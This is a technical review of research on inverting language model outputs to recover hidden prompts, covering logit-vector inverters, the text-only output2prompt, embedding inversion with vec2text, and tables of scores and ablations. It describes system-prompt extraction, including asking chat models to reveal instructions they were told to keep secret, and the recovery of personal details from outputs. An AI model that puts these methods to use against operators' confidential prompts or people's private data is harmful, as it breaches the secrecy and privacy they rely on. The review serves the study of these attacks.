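It is unclear which score these settings should produce for the chat model. Nazir and colleagues list two single-step inverters for Llama 2 Chat, one with a BLEU of 51.7 and an exact match of 17.0%, and another, which they describe as a variant optimised for this target, with 58.3 and 23.4%. The original paper, by Morris and colleagues, has the same discrepancy, with a BLEU of 58.26 in the results table but 52 in the text. Morris and colleagues describe only one set of training settings, so a faithful reproduction could score about six points below the figure in their table. For the base model, both papers report a BLEU of 59.2.

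### How the ablations work

Morris and colleagues ran their ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, on a smaller scale, using one million examples and prompts of at most 16 tokens. Each inverter made 40 passes through the data, processing 40 million examples, counting repeats, compared with about 231 million for the main models. By default, the target was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the inverter was T5-small, with 60 million.

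| Change from the baseline | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| Raw logits instead of log-probabilities | 29.9 | 51.1 |
| Single projection instead of blocks | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision | 39.7 | 61.3 |
| Inverter with 220 million parameters | 44.5 | 65.4 |
| Inverter with 738 million parameters | 47.8 | 67.5 |
| Target with 355 million parameters | 38.4 | 59.8 |
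| Target with 774 million parameters | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| Target with 1,558 million parameters | 39.2 | 60.0 |

The BLEU scores have standard errors of about 1.5, except the single projection's, which has one of 0.2. If the errors were independent, two scores would need to differ by about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The real threshold may be lower, because the inverters were probably tested on the same prompts. But these standard errors reflect only the choice of test prompts, not how much the score would vary if the same design were trained again.

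The baseline scores about 20 points below the main inverter even though its prompts are much shorter, which shows how much the smaller network and shorter training reduce performance. The table is useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting their scores at full scale.

The paper also states that the vocabulary size of 32,000 and the embedding size of 768 apply to all experiments. They can't both apply here, since GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and T5-small has embeddings of 512 numbers. With these sizes, the block formula gives the baseline inverter 99 pseudo-embeddings instead of 42.

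### The form of the input

Compressing the vector into a single projection reduced BLEU to 4.1, no better than the 4.6 that the inverter reached when it received only the highest probability, so it gained practically nothing from the rest. Morris and colleagues attribute this to information lost in the smaller representation. Nazir and colleagues later matched the block design with a single compressed vector, so a small input can work if the compression keeps the right information. The blocks are the safe choice for building an inverter from the full vector, and a learned projection needs testing on a small run first.

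More surprisingly, using raw logits instead of log-probabilities lowered BLEU by 8.6 points, or 22%, which is about four times the standard error of the difference. Logits contain everything that log-probabilities do, plus one constant that softmax removes, so the drop must come from the network being less able to use the information in that form.

The constant is a plausible cause. The log-probability of token i is

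log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the second term depends on the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. It differs from prompt to prompt and shifts every number in the vector by the same amount. A block's network reads only its own part of the vector, so it has no way to calculate the shift and subtract it. A logit of 5 could mean a likely token after one prompt and an unlikely one after another. The encoder could correct for this later, but it would have to learn to do so from the training examples, while softmax does it exactly and for free. Rounding might add to the problem, because 16-bit formats have coarser steps for numbers far from zero.

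It is worth normalising the outputs before the inverter reads them, even when the raw logits are available. An inverter also loses nothing when a service returns log-probabilities but not logits. The ablations did not include plain probabilities, which would probably do badly because the entries for unlikely tokens would average less than one millionth, and the network would have trouble distinguishing them from zero.

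### Precision

A rough calculation suggests why training at 32 bits made no clear difference. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, each would have a log-probability of −10.4, and many of the unlikely tokens will be lower. Between −8 and −16, bfloat16 stores numbers in steps of 0.0625, so rounding changes an entry by at most about 0.03. Doubling a token's probability raises its log-probability by 0.69, or 11 steps. That is much larger than the rounding error, but a 1% change in probability would usually be lost.

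The sample command in vec2text trains the inverter in bfloat16 but runs the target model in float16. In the same range, float16 has steps of 0.0078, one-eighth the size of bfloat16's. Float16 covers a much narrower range of magnitudes, but log-probabilities fit comfortably within it, so it is the better of the two formats for storing vectors on disk.

### The size of the inverter

A larger inverter gave the clearest improvement. Going from T5-small to T5-large raised BLEU by 9.3 points, or 24%, with the same number of training steps. Morris and colleagues infer that simply scaling up the inverter should make prompt recovery more accurate. They didn't test inverters beyond hundreds of millions of parameters, so they can't tell where the improvement would stop.

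The gains appear to slow as the models grow. BLEU rose by about 3.2 points per doubling in size from 60 million to 220 million parameters, and by about 1.9 points per doubling from 220 million to 738 million. The second increase totaled 3.3 points, which is small enough that much of it could be chance. T5-base achieves about two-thirds of the total improvement with less than a third of T5-large's parameters, so it is a reasonable default for a limited budget.

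The comparison of model sizes doesn't show which size is best for a fixed amount of computation, because a larger model does more computation in each training step. A small inverter trained for 12 times as long might close part of the gap. Larger models also have larger embeddings, with 512 numbers in T5-small, 768 in T5-base and 1,024 in T5-large. For GPT-2's vocabulary, this reduces the number of blocks from 99 to 66 and then 50, so each block holds more tokens. Some of the improvement could come from the larger blocks and their wider networks, though the extra capacity of T5 itself is the more natural explanation.

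### The size of the target model

The BLEU scores for four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1,558 million parameters, lie within one point of each other, even though the larger models process the prompt through many more layers. Morris and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on image classifiers, where more layers made the input harder to reconstruct.

*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by searching for the input that produces a given output instead of training an inverter. It reports results for language models from 33 million to 3 billion parameters and finds that performance depends mostly on vocabulary size and input length. The agreement between two such different methods makes it less likely that the flat scores are specific to the T5 inverter.

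The GPT-2 comparison used T5-small as the inverter for all four targets, which may be a weakness because the experiments on inverter size show that T5-small leaves much of the available information unused. If the inverter limits the scores, the targets could differ in how much they reveal about the prompt without affecting the scores. Repeating the comparison with T5-large would test this. The largest GPT-2 is also small by current standards, and all four models share the same vocabulary and had similar training.

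Given this result, someone planning an inverter can sensibly try out a design on a small model from the same family, since recording its outputs takes much less compute. An operator is unlikely to protect a hidden prompt by moving to a larger model. Each model size may still need its own inverter. When Morris and colleagues applied inverters trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to the larger versions, token F1 on prompts like those in the training set fell by more than 20 points.

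### Telling the inverter which number belongs to which word

The block design gives T5 no direct information about the meaning of each entry. T5 has an embedding for the word "goal", and the target model's vector has a probability for "goal", but T5 has to learn the connection between them during training. Morris and colleagues suggest that future inverters could provide this connection from the start by combining the probabilities with token embeddings.

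A later inverter does this. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, first match the tokens of the target model to those in the inverter's own vocabulary. They then add up the inverter's word embeddings, weighted by the target model's output for each word:

e = Σⱼ pⱼEⱼ

where Eⱼ is the inverter's embedding of token j and pⱼ is its weight. A learned projection adjusts the result before the inverter decodes it, and training uses the same cross-entropy loss as before. When the target model gives "goal" a high probability, e moves towards the embedding of "goal", which T5 already associates with football. The inverter doesn't have to learn this from the training pairs.

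However, a weighted sum can hide differences between distributions. Take three tokens with two-number embeddings: "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.2) and "tax" at (0, 1). Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give a sum of (0.861, 0.139), and probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give almost the same sum, (0.860, 0.140). Real embeddings have about a thousand numbers, so they keep far more detail, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. If the sum runs over all of them, the scheme resembles the single projection that scored 4.1 in the ablations.

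The choice of weights also matters. With ordinary probabilities, the few most likely tokens dominate the sum, and the long tail of unlikely tokens, which the single-step inverter relies on, contributes almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues describe the weights as log-probabilities, which would make the unlikely tokens dominate instead because their values are the most negative. Matching tokens can also lose information. Nazir and colleagues count only 9,651 tokens that Llama 2 shares with Llama 3, less than a third of Llama 2's vocabulary. The block scheme avoids this problem because it doesn't use the tokens' identities.

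Forming one weighted sum per block could combine the advantages of plain blocks and a single weighted sum over the whole vocabulary. A fair test would train all three designs on the same prompts and target model.

### A less accurate inverter for a different purpose

Zhou and colleagues built their inverter from Flan-T5-Large, a version of T5-large further trained on instructions. They trained it for 30 passes over the data, with 256 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.0005, and kept the embeddings at 32 bits for numerical stability. The target was the 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models for research. They then used the inverter, without retraining, on the Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

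They count an inversion as high quality if its token F1 exceeds 30% and its BLEU exceeds 15. Morris and colleagues' inverter reaches a token F1 of 78% and a BLEU of 59 on the Llama 2 base model. Even the inverter that Ye and colleagues retrained on small datasets would pass the BLEU threshold, although it recovered almost no prompts exactly.

Such a low standard can be enough because the aim is to make a language model forget personal information without using the original records, and for that the inverter's text only has to resemble the kind of data the model memorised. Zhou and colleagues take sentence templates from the personal data in the target model's training set and fill them with random substitutes for the names, addresses and other details. They run the target model on these sentences, and the inverter turns its outputs into new text. A language model marks the personal details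 in that text. Finally, they train a small set of added weights in the target model to predict the marked details worse while still predicting the surrounding words well.

To measure the effect, they first planted 500 samples of personal information in the training data of the three Pythia models, repeating each sample 10 to 100 times. In the main test on general text, the 410-million-parameter model initially reproduced the planted continuations exactly in 20.4% of attempts. The procedure reduced this rate to zero, as it did for the other two sizes. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.39 to 8.83. The synthetic text did nearly as well as the real personal data, which also brought the rate to zero and raised perplexity to 8.69.

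These results give little evidence about the inverter's accuracy. The templates already have the form of the planted data before the inverter processes them, so they might work as training text on their own. In their ablations, Zhou and colleagues vary the forgetting method, the layers it changes and the amount of synthetic text. Training on the filled-in templates without the inversion step, as a comparison, would show how much the inverter contributes.

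## How accurate the recovered prompts are and where they go wrong

In the first results for this task, the inverter that Morris and colleagues trained for the Llama 2 base model exactly recovered 26.6% of prompts resembling its training data, and their inverter for the chat model recovered 23.4%. The multi-step inverters of Nazir and colleagues have since recovered about half of such prompts exactly. The earlier single-step scores are still the best guide to how much of a prompt can be recovered from one probability vector and which details get lost.

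### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Morris and colleagues also tested both inverters on two collections outside the training data: Alpaca Code, which consists of programming requests, and Anthropic HH, which has messages from research on making an AI assistant helpful and harmless and contains a lot of toxic content.

| Target model | Test prompts | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
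| Llama 2 base | Instructions-2M | 59.2 ± 2.1 | 26.6 ± 2.8 | 77.8 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 base | Alpaca Code | 46.2 ± 1.8 | 10.5 ± 1.9 | 74.9 ± 1.1 |
| Llama 2 base | Anthropic HH | 25.1 ± 1.6 | 6.3 ± 1.6 | 55.8 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Instructions-2M | 58.3 ± 1.8 | 23.4 ± 2.7 | 75.8 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Alpaca Code | 44.4 ± 1.8 | 8.2 ± 1.7 | 73.9 ± 1.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Anthropic HH | 25.6 ± 1.7 | 6.6 ± 1.6 | 54.2 ± 1.5 |

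On the coding prompts, token F1 is only two or three points lower than on familiar prompts, yet the inverters recover less than half as many prompts exactly. Programming requests reuse a small set of phrases, which may be why the inverters still find almost as many of the right words. On Anthropic HH, all three scores fall sharply.

The number after each ± is the standard error. It estimates how far the score would typically move if the researchers drew a different set of test prompts of the same size. For exact match, it follows from the recovery rate p and the number of prompts n:

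standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.234 and 256 prompts, this gives 2.65 percentage points, in line with the published 2.7. The true rate probably lies within two standard errors of the score, so between about 18% and 29% for the chat model and between 21% and 32% for the base model. These ranges overlap too much to show which model is easier to invert. On Anthropic HH, the difference comes down to a single prompt, with 17 exact recoveries for the chat model and 16 for the base model. (The paper prints one of the standard errors there as 160, a slip for 1.60.)

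Morris and colleagues suggest that the extra training of chat models may reduce the information in their probabilities. They base this on a BLEU score of 52 for the chat model, reported in their text, but their table gives 58.3.

### Conflicting figures for the same inverter

The BLEU score of 52 probably comes from a different inverter or a different test run. Nazir and colleagues list two single-step inverters for the chat model. L2T has a BLEU that rounds to 52, while the optimised variant, L2T++, has the scores given in the 2023 table.

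Two more measurements help settle which row to trust. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024), which introduced the text-only inverter output2prompt, reports its own figures for the single-step inverter. Nazir and colleagues also trained their own single-step inverter, which takes as input a compressed vector with essentially the same information.

| Inverter for Llama 2 Chat | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Token F1 | Exact, Alpaca Code (%) | Exact, Anthropic HH (%) |
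|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 51.7 | 17.0 | 70.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| L2T++ | 58.3 | 23.4 | 75.8 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Figures from Zhang and colleagues | 53.4 | 26.6 | 75.7 | not given | not given |
| Compressed vector, one step | 55.3 | 24.3 | 72.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The standard errors suggest that the L2T and L2T++ rows come from separate test runs. L2T's 17.0% has a standard error of 2.7, which fits 34 prompts out of 200, and L2T++'s 23.4% fits 60 out of 256. The L2T row may be left over from an earlier round of experiments, with its average remaining in the text of the 2023 paper after the table changed.

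The choice between L2T and L2T++ matters most for unfamiliar prompts, where L2T++ recovers more than three times as many exactly. The compressed-vector inverter scores close to L2T++ on familiar prompts but close to L2T on unfamiliar ones, and its standard errors are much smaller because it was tested on about 1,000 prompts. A single vector therefore seems enough to recover about a quarter of familiar chat prompts exactly, and between 2% and 8% of unfamiliar ones. The 8% figure comes from L2T++, whose special features nobody has described.

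For both the chat and base models, Zhang and colleagues report BLEU scores about four or five points lower than those in the 2023 table, although their token F1 is within half a point and their exact match is two or three points higher. A weaker inverter would have lowered all three scores, so the two papers probably computed BLEU differently, for instance by splitting the text into words in another way or treating short prompts differently. BLEU scores from different papers on this task are therefore hard to compare when they are only a few points apart.

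The two abstracts of the paper by Morris and colleagues also disagree. The abstract in the version published at ICLR 2024 gives a BLEU of 59, a token F1 of 78 and an exact match of 27%, which are the base model's scores after rounding. The abstract on the conference website gives 59, 77 and 23%. The 23% fits the chat model, but that model's BLEU and F1 round to 58 and 76, so the combination matches neither row of the table. The website may have kept an abstract from an earlier draft. The table's exact-match scores, 26.6% for the base model and 23.4% for the chat model, are the better ones to cite.

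The abstract of Nazir and colleagues' paper mentions an improvement from 17% to 60%. The 17% is output2prompt's exact-match score on Alpaca Code and is unrelated to L2T's 17.0% on familiar prompts.

### What a general-purpose model can do with the probabilities

Morris and colleagues compared their trained inverter with simpler methods, the first of which was to give the probabilities to GPT-4. They took the 100 most likely tokens after each prompt and subtracted each token's usual frequency, which moved common words down the list. They gave GPT-4 three of these lists with the prompts that produced them, then a new list without its prompt. One example prompt was a question about who painted the Mona Lisa, and its list began with "Leon" and "Da".

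Even with hints like these, GPT-4 reached a BLEU of only 6.1 for the chat model and 3.0 for the base model, and it recovered no prompt exactly. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse. But GPT-4 had only 100 probabilities to work from, while the inverter had 32,000. When Morris and colleagues limited a small trained inverter to the top 100 tokens, it reached a BLEU of only 8.0, even though its prompts were easier, with at most 16 tokens. Most of GPT-4's disadvantage could therefore come from the missing probabilities.

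Besides the three usual scores, Morris and colleagues' 2023 paper reports cosine similarity, which is misleading. It converts the original and recovered prompts to embeddings and measures how closely these point in the same direction. The paper's chat inverter scores 93.6 out of 100, but GPT-4's almost entirely wrong guesses still score 79.3, so useful differences between methods fall within the top fifth of the scale. Nazir and colleagues dropped the measure because it tends to be very high for every method.

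### Asking the target model directly

The other baseline was to ask the target model for its prompt. Morris and colleagues collected 20 such requests and tried each on every model. For the base model, they added the request to the end of the hidden prompt. For the chat model, they put the hidden prompt in the system instructions, with an order not to reveal it, and sent the request as a user message. The table compares exact-match rates in per cent.

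| Target and test prompts | Inverter | Average request | Best request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Instructions-2M | 26.6 | 5.4 | 36.5 |
| Base, Alpaca Code | 10.5 | 12.7 | 61.5 |
| Base, Anthropic HH | 6.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| Chat, Instructions-2M | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, Alpaca Code | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, Anthropic HH | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

On the base model, the best request recovers prompts more accurately than the inverter in every comparison, and on unfamiliar prompts even the average request does. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of base models to repeat earlier text word for word. Copying works equally well for any subject, so unfamiliar prompts don't reduce its accuracy as they do a trained inverter's.

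The "best request" figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best request after seeing the test results. The request that did best on both outside collections had a token F1 of 46.5 on Instructions-2M, compared with 68.4 for the request that did best there. Requests also tend to work completely or fail badly. On Instructions-2M, the best request recovered more base-model prompts exactly than the inverter did, but its BLEU was lower (54.4 against 59.2) because its failures were further from the true prompts.

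None of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model, and the best one had a BLEU score of 14.9. This may be partly because the model was told not to reveal its prompt, since no test left that instruction out. In a later test with 27 requests, Zhang and colleagues measured a best-case BLEU of 31.2 for the chat model, again with no exact matches. The standard error of 7.8 implies that they used very few prompts. Services that conceal instructions mostly run chat models, so the chat results are the ones that matter in practice, and the inverter clearly did better on chat models than asking for the prompt did.

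### One vector against 64 replies

Morris and colleagues also trained a T5-base model to recover prompts from Llama 2 Chat's written replies. It reached a BLEU of 25.6 and a token F1 of 65.1 but recovered no prompts exactly. They concluded that a probability vector contains more usable information about the prompt than the model's text does. Less than a year later, output2prompt recovered 21.1% of chat prompts and 41.0% of base-model prompts exactly from text alone. Nazir and colleagues repeat these figures in their comparison.

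Both text inverters start from T5-base. Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on only 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, about 1.3% of the collection, in three passes. The main difference is that output2prompt reads 64 replies per prompt, while the earlier inverter read one. Each of the 64 replies is up to 64 tokens long for the chat model and 32 for the base model.

The replies also need to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1.5. Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax:

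pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Raising the temperature τ makes unlikely tokens turn up more often, so the replies vary more. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising τ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the most likely token's probability from 0.665 to 0.563 and raises the least likely token's from 0.090 to 0.148. At a temperature of 1, output2prompt's BLEU on the chat model dropped from 56.9 to 45.0.

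An encoder normally compares every token with every other, so reading 64 replies of 64 tokens together would take 4,096², or 16.8 million, comparisons. Zhang and colleagues have the encoder process each reply separately, which takes 64 × 64², or about 262,000, and only the decoder uses all the replies at once. This lowered exact match on the chat model from 25.0% to 21.1% and BLEU from 60.6 to 56.8, though they describe the loss in accuracy as slight.

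With enough replies, someone could estimate the whole probability vector from their first tokens. But 64 replies can show at most 64 of the 32,000 possible tokens, and a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million replies. Output2prompt must therefore get its information mainly from the rest of each reply. For example, when the prompt asks which of several energy sources is nonrenewable, the replies name coal, use the word "nonrenewable" and often explain the term.

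Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why their inverter can do better. Enough replies hold more information than one vector, and a model already trained on text is easier to adapt to replies than to a list of probabilities. Good evidence supports the first reason. Output2prompt needed 32 replies to pass the single-step inverter on BLEU. The gains had nearly stopped by 64 replies, and going to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point.

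A result from Ye and colleagues supports the second reason. They showed GPT-4o four replies paired with their prompts, then asked it to recover the prompts behind other replies. Without any training, it averaged a BLEU of 26.8 and an exact match of 4.3% over eight collections. GPT-4 recovered no prompts exactly when given lists of probabilities. The two tests used different prompts and different versions of the model, so only the broad contrast between their results is meaningful.

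In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, which use the same calculation for both methods, the result depends on the target model:

| Target model | Inverter | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Single-step | 53.4 ± 1.1 | 26.6 ± 1.4 | 75.7 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Output2prompt | 56.8 ± 1.1 | 21.1 ± 1.3 | 79.5 ± 0.6 |
| Llama 2 base | Single-step | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 ± 1.4 | 77.3 ± 0.7 |
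| Llama 2 base | Output2prompt | 67.7 ± 1.1 | 41.0 ± 1.6 | 83.8 ± 0.7 |

Recovering the prompt from text gives better scores on every measure for the base model. For the chat model, it recovers more of the right words but fewer prompts perfectly. This fits Nazir and colleagues' observation that base models tend to repeat the prompt verbatim, while chat models tend to paraphrase it, which keeps the subject but loses the wording.

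The 2023 claim therefore holds only in a narrow form, that one vector was more useful than one reply, at least for the inverters that Morris and colleagues trained. Probabilities aren't necessarily more useful than text in general, because an attacker can usually collect many replies. Output2prompt needs far fewer training prompts, but its advantage in training data is smaller than that suggests, because Zhang and colleagues had to generate 64 replies to each prompt, or 1.9 million in total.

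Unfamiliar prompts are also a problem for text-only inverters. Nazir and colleagues ran output2prompt on the chat model with the two outside collections. It recovered 16.9% of the Alpaca Code prompts exactly, twice as many as L2T++, but only 1.2% of the Anthropic HH prompts, compared with 6.6% for L2T++ and 2.0% for L2T. Refusals may explain the Anthropic HH result. If the target model refuses harmful requests in similar words each time, 64 replies provide little more information than one, while the probabilities behind a refusal still vary with the prompt.

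The BLEU score of output2prompt was just 2.5 on messages that people had typed to ChatGPT, taken from the ShareGPT collection. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone who wants to copy an application doesn't need the exact wording, and they asked GPT-4o whether the recovered and true prompts would probably produce similar outputs. It answered yes for 83% of the familiar prompts and 44% of the ShareGPT ones. The researchers found these judgments noisy, as GPT-4o sometimes rejected recovered prompts that were very similar to the true ones.

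### A newer text-only inverter, scored differently

Suhail and colleagues report much higher exact-match rates for their inverter PTP, which starts from a single reply and works backwards to the prompt. They tested only methods that read text and did not rerun the single-step inverter, which appears in their paper only in a comparison of what each method requires. The paper therefore provides no new evidence on how recovering prompts from probabilities compares with recovering them from text.

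The scores that Suhail and colleagues report can't be compared with the 2023 ones either. With the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B as the target and 100 test prompts from ShareGPT, they report an exact match of 64.77% for PTP and 25.44% for the best version of output2prompt. Under the usual definition, 100 prompts can only give whole percentages. Exact match is also higher than token F1 for both inverters, which is impossible because every exactly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%. The paper defines exact match in the usual way, but its figures look more like the average share of tokens that match.

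PTP also has a higher BLEU score than output2prompt, 63.1 against 40.6. But output2prompt scores higher on the two measures of meaning and on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the original and recovered prompts share in the same order. The test prompts seem unusually easy. Without training on ShareGPT, output2prompt has a BLEU of 34.3 here, compared with 2.5 in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The two tests used different target models, and the prompts in the newer study were selected to be about 25 to 30 tokens long.

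If a BLEU of 63 from one reply carried over to Llama 2, it would cast doubt on even the narrow form of the 2023 claim. Suhail and colleagues report only one test with Llama 2 Chat, where BLEU was 17, although the inverter was built on Qwen and used a different vocabulary. Training PTP and the single-step inverter for the same target and testing them on the same prompts would answer the question.

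### The right structure with the wrong names

Morris and colleagues show seven randomly chosen recoveries of familiar prompts. Two are perfect, and in all seven the inverter correctly predicted whether the prompt ended in punctuation. The last token strongly and directly affects the next-token probabilities, so final punctuation is probably the easiest part of a prompt to recover.

Names are much harder to recover. The inverter turned a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into "What is the Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program?" Another prompt was a question about whether the publication of John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* in 1937 meant that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. The inverter produced the same kind of question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, 1951 and the Pulitzer Prize.

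The inverter named the wrong book but gave the correct publication year for Salinger's novel, 1951. According to Morris and colleagues, the target model's probabilities favoured neither title. T5 had learned about both books during pretraining, and the decoder supplied missing details that were consistent with each other. Such errors are hard to spot without knowing the true prompt, because the recovered text is fluent and consistent.

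Other errors change the meaning while leaving most of the words in place. One prompt was a question about how workplace policies reduce unconscious bias, but the inverter's output was a question about how unconscious bias affects workplace policies. Token F1 ignores word order, so the reversal barely lowers the score. In the example that opens the paper, the hidden instructions forbid an assistant to give legal advice, and the recovered ones forbid medical advice. An auditor relying on this otherwise close recovery would be wrong about which topic the operator had prohibited.

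### Recovered prompts that are too long

The inverter's output is about the right length for prompts like those in its training data but far too long for unfamiliar ones. On Anthropic HH, Morris and colleagues found that the recovered prompts averaged 39.5 tokens, compared with 17.9 for the true prompts.

Excess length alone sharply limits the scores. If a recovered prompt of 39.5 tokens contained all 17.9 true tokens, recall would be 100%, but precision would be 45% (17.9 / 39.5) and token F1 would be 62%. The inverters' actual scores on this collection are 54 and 56. The calculation is only a rough guide because these figures are averages over prompts of varying lengths, but excess length could account for most of the drop from the scores on familiar prompts.

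The inverter's training prompts average about 20 words, well short of 39.5 tokens, so it is not simply reproducing their typical length. Perhaps an unfamiliar vector does not clearly indicate where the decoder should stop, so it keeps adding plausible text.

Output2prompt's recoveries drift towards the length of the prompts it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained a version on system prompts of about 200 tokens and tested it on shorter and longer ones. True prompts averaging 108 tokens produced recoveries averaging 173 tokens, and prompts averaging 433 tokens produced recoveries averaging 204. For the longest prompts, BLEU fell to 14.0, from 36.7 at the training length, but cosine similarity fell only from 97.8 to 97.4, even though the recoveries were on average less than half as long as the true prompts.

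### Personal details

Morris and colleagues separately tested how often the inverter recovers personal information. They inserted details from Wikibio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and Synthbio, a collection of invented ones, into templates based on Instructions-2M. They then counted how often the inverter reproduced each detail. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Detail | Base, Synthbio | Base, Wikibio | Chat, Synthbio | Chat, Wikibio |
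|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 87.2 | 75.7 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Nationality | 64.5 | 34.2 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Month | 15.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| Day | 9.0 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
| First name | 5.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Last name | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The number of possible answers doesn't explain the pattern. There are about 200 countries and only 12 months, yet the inverters recover countries correctly four to ten times as often as months. Guessing a month at random would be right 8% of the time, about the same as the lowest score for months.

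A better explanation is that some details affect the target model's answer more than others. In a question about the capital of Uzbekistan, the country determines the next few words, but when the task is to put a line of text in lower case, the date in that line has little influence on the first word of the reply. Countries are probably also more common in the training prompts than the other details.

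The scoring seems strict about spelling and lenient about everything else. For a Wikibio prompt about an "egyptian" musician, the inverter's "Egyptian" counted as an error. Lower-case entries like this may be why nationality scores are about half as high on Wikibio as on Synthbio. Another prompt was a question about which day of the week a date falls on. The inverter returned a request to convert a date to another format, which got credit because both contained "01".

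In the examples, the recovered names partly resemble the originals. "Raoul" became "Ray", "Bessy" became "Betty", and "Andrejs Kisins" became "André". The vector apparently holds some information about how a name begins, and the decoder completes it with a more common name. Capitalization can't explain the low scores, because names in Synthbio are capitalized normally and the inverters still got fewer than 6% of its first names and 2% of its last names right.

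## Trying to improve a guess by repeated correction

The single-step inverter writes one prompt and stops. Anyone who can run the target model could feed that prompt back in and see whether it produces the same probabilities. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), published a month earlier, uses this kind of comparison to recover text from embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent what a passage is about. The method is called vec2text, as is the code library that now includes the prompt inverter.

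### Guess, embed, compare, rewrite

An embedding model φ turns a text x into a vector e = φ(x). GTR-base, the open model behind the main results, produces 768 numbers per text. Someone who has e but not x begins with a first guess from a T5-base inverter, then runs this guess through the same embedding model to get a second vector. A corrector, another T5-base network, reads the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It then writes a new text,

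x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ~ p(x | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾))

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the guess after t corrections. The new text goes through the embedding model in turn, and the cycle repeats.

To train the corrector, the researchers collected first guesses for the training texts, embedded them, and taught the network to write the true text. The network learns to make only one correction, but they applied it up to 50 times in a row.

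In one example, the true text introduces Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong day, year and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that of the true text. The next version had the right year and profession. The one after that had the right day and town and lacked only a comma, which the last correction added.

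### How much the corrections add

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiment with the released model weights. The table shows both sets of results for 32-token passages from Wikipedia.

| Method | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeat | Exact match (%), original | Exact match (%), repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
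| Best of several first guesses | 34.5 | 34.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 49.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 58.2 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 84.6 | 40.6 | 59.1 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |

The beam search in the last row works on whole texts. With a width of 8, the system keeps eight guesses, writes eight corrections of each, embeds all 64, and keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. Over 50 rounds, this takes up to 3,200 runs of the embedding model for one short passage.

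Recovering 92% of passages requires both selection and correction. Choosing the best of several first guesses by their embeddings recovers only 1%, because the true text is almost never among them. Correcting a single guess without selection recovers 40.6%. That figure is less certain than the others, since Morris and colleagues report 52.0% for 50 rounds without beam search elsewhere in the same paper, and the replication recovered 59.1%.

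The corrector also needs the guess's embedding. A version given only the target embedding and the words of the guess recovered 4.2% of passages after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the full version. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. After 20 rounds, the corrector recovered 50.0% of passages when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

Seputis and colleagues did not train any models, so their results confirm the released model's performance but not that the training recipe can be reproduced. They also found that the correction loop depends heavily on text length. On 32-token texts, a model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8% exactly, whereas the original paper reports 60.9% for a model trained at the shorter length.

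*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) retrained both networks for GTR-base and two commercial embedding models. With up to five corrections and no beam search, the networks recovered between 6.0% and 47.4% of short texts, ignoring capitalization. The paper reports no scores for the first guess alone, so we can't tell how much the corrections helped. The networks were trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, which may have lowered their scores on the test texts of only 60 to 80 characters.

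### The same loop on probability vectors

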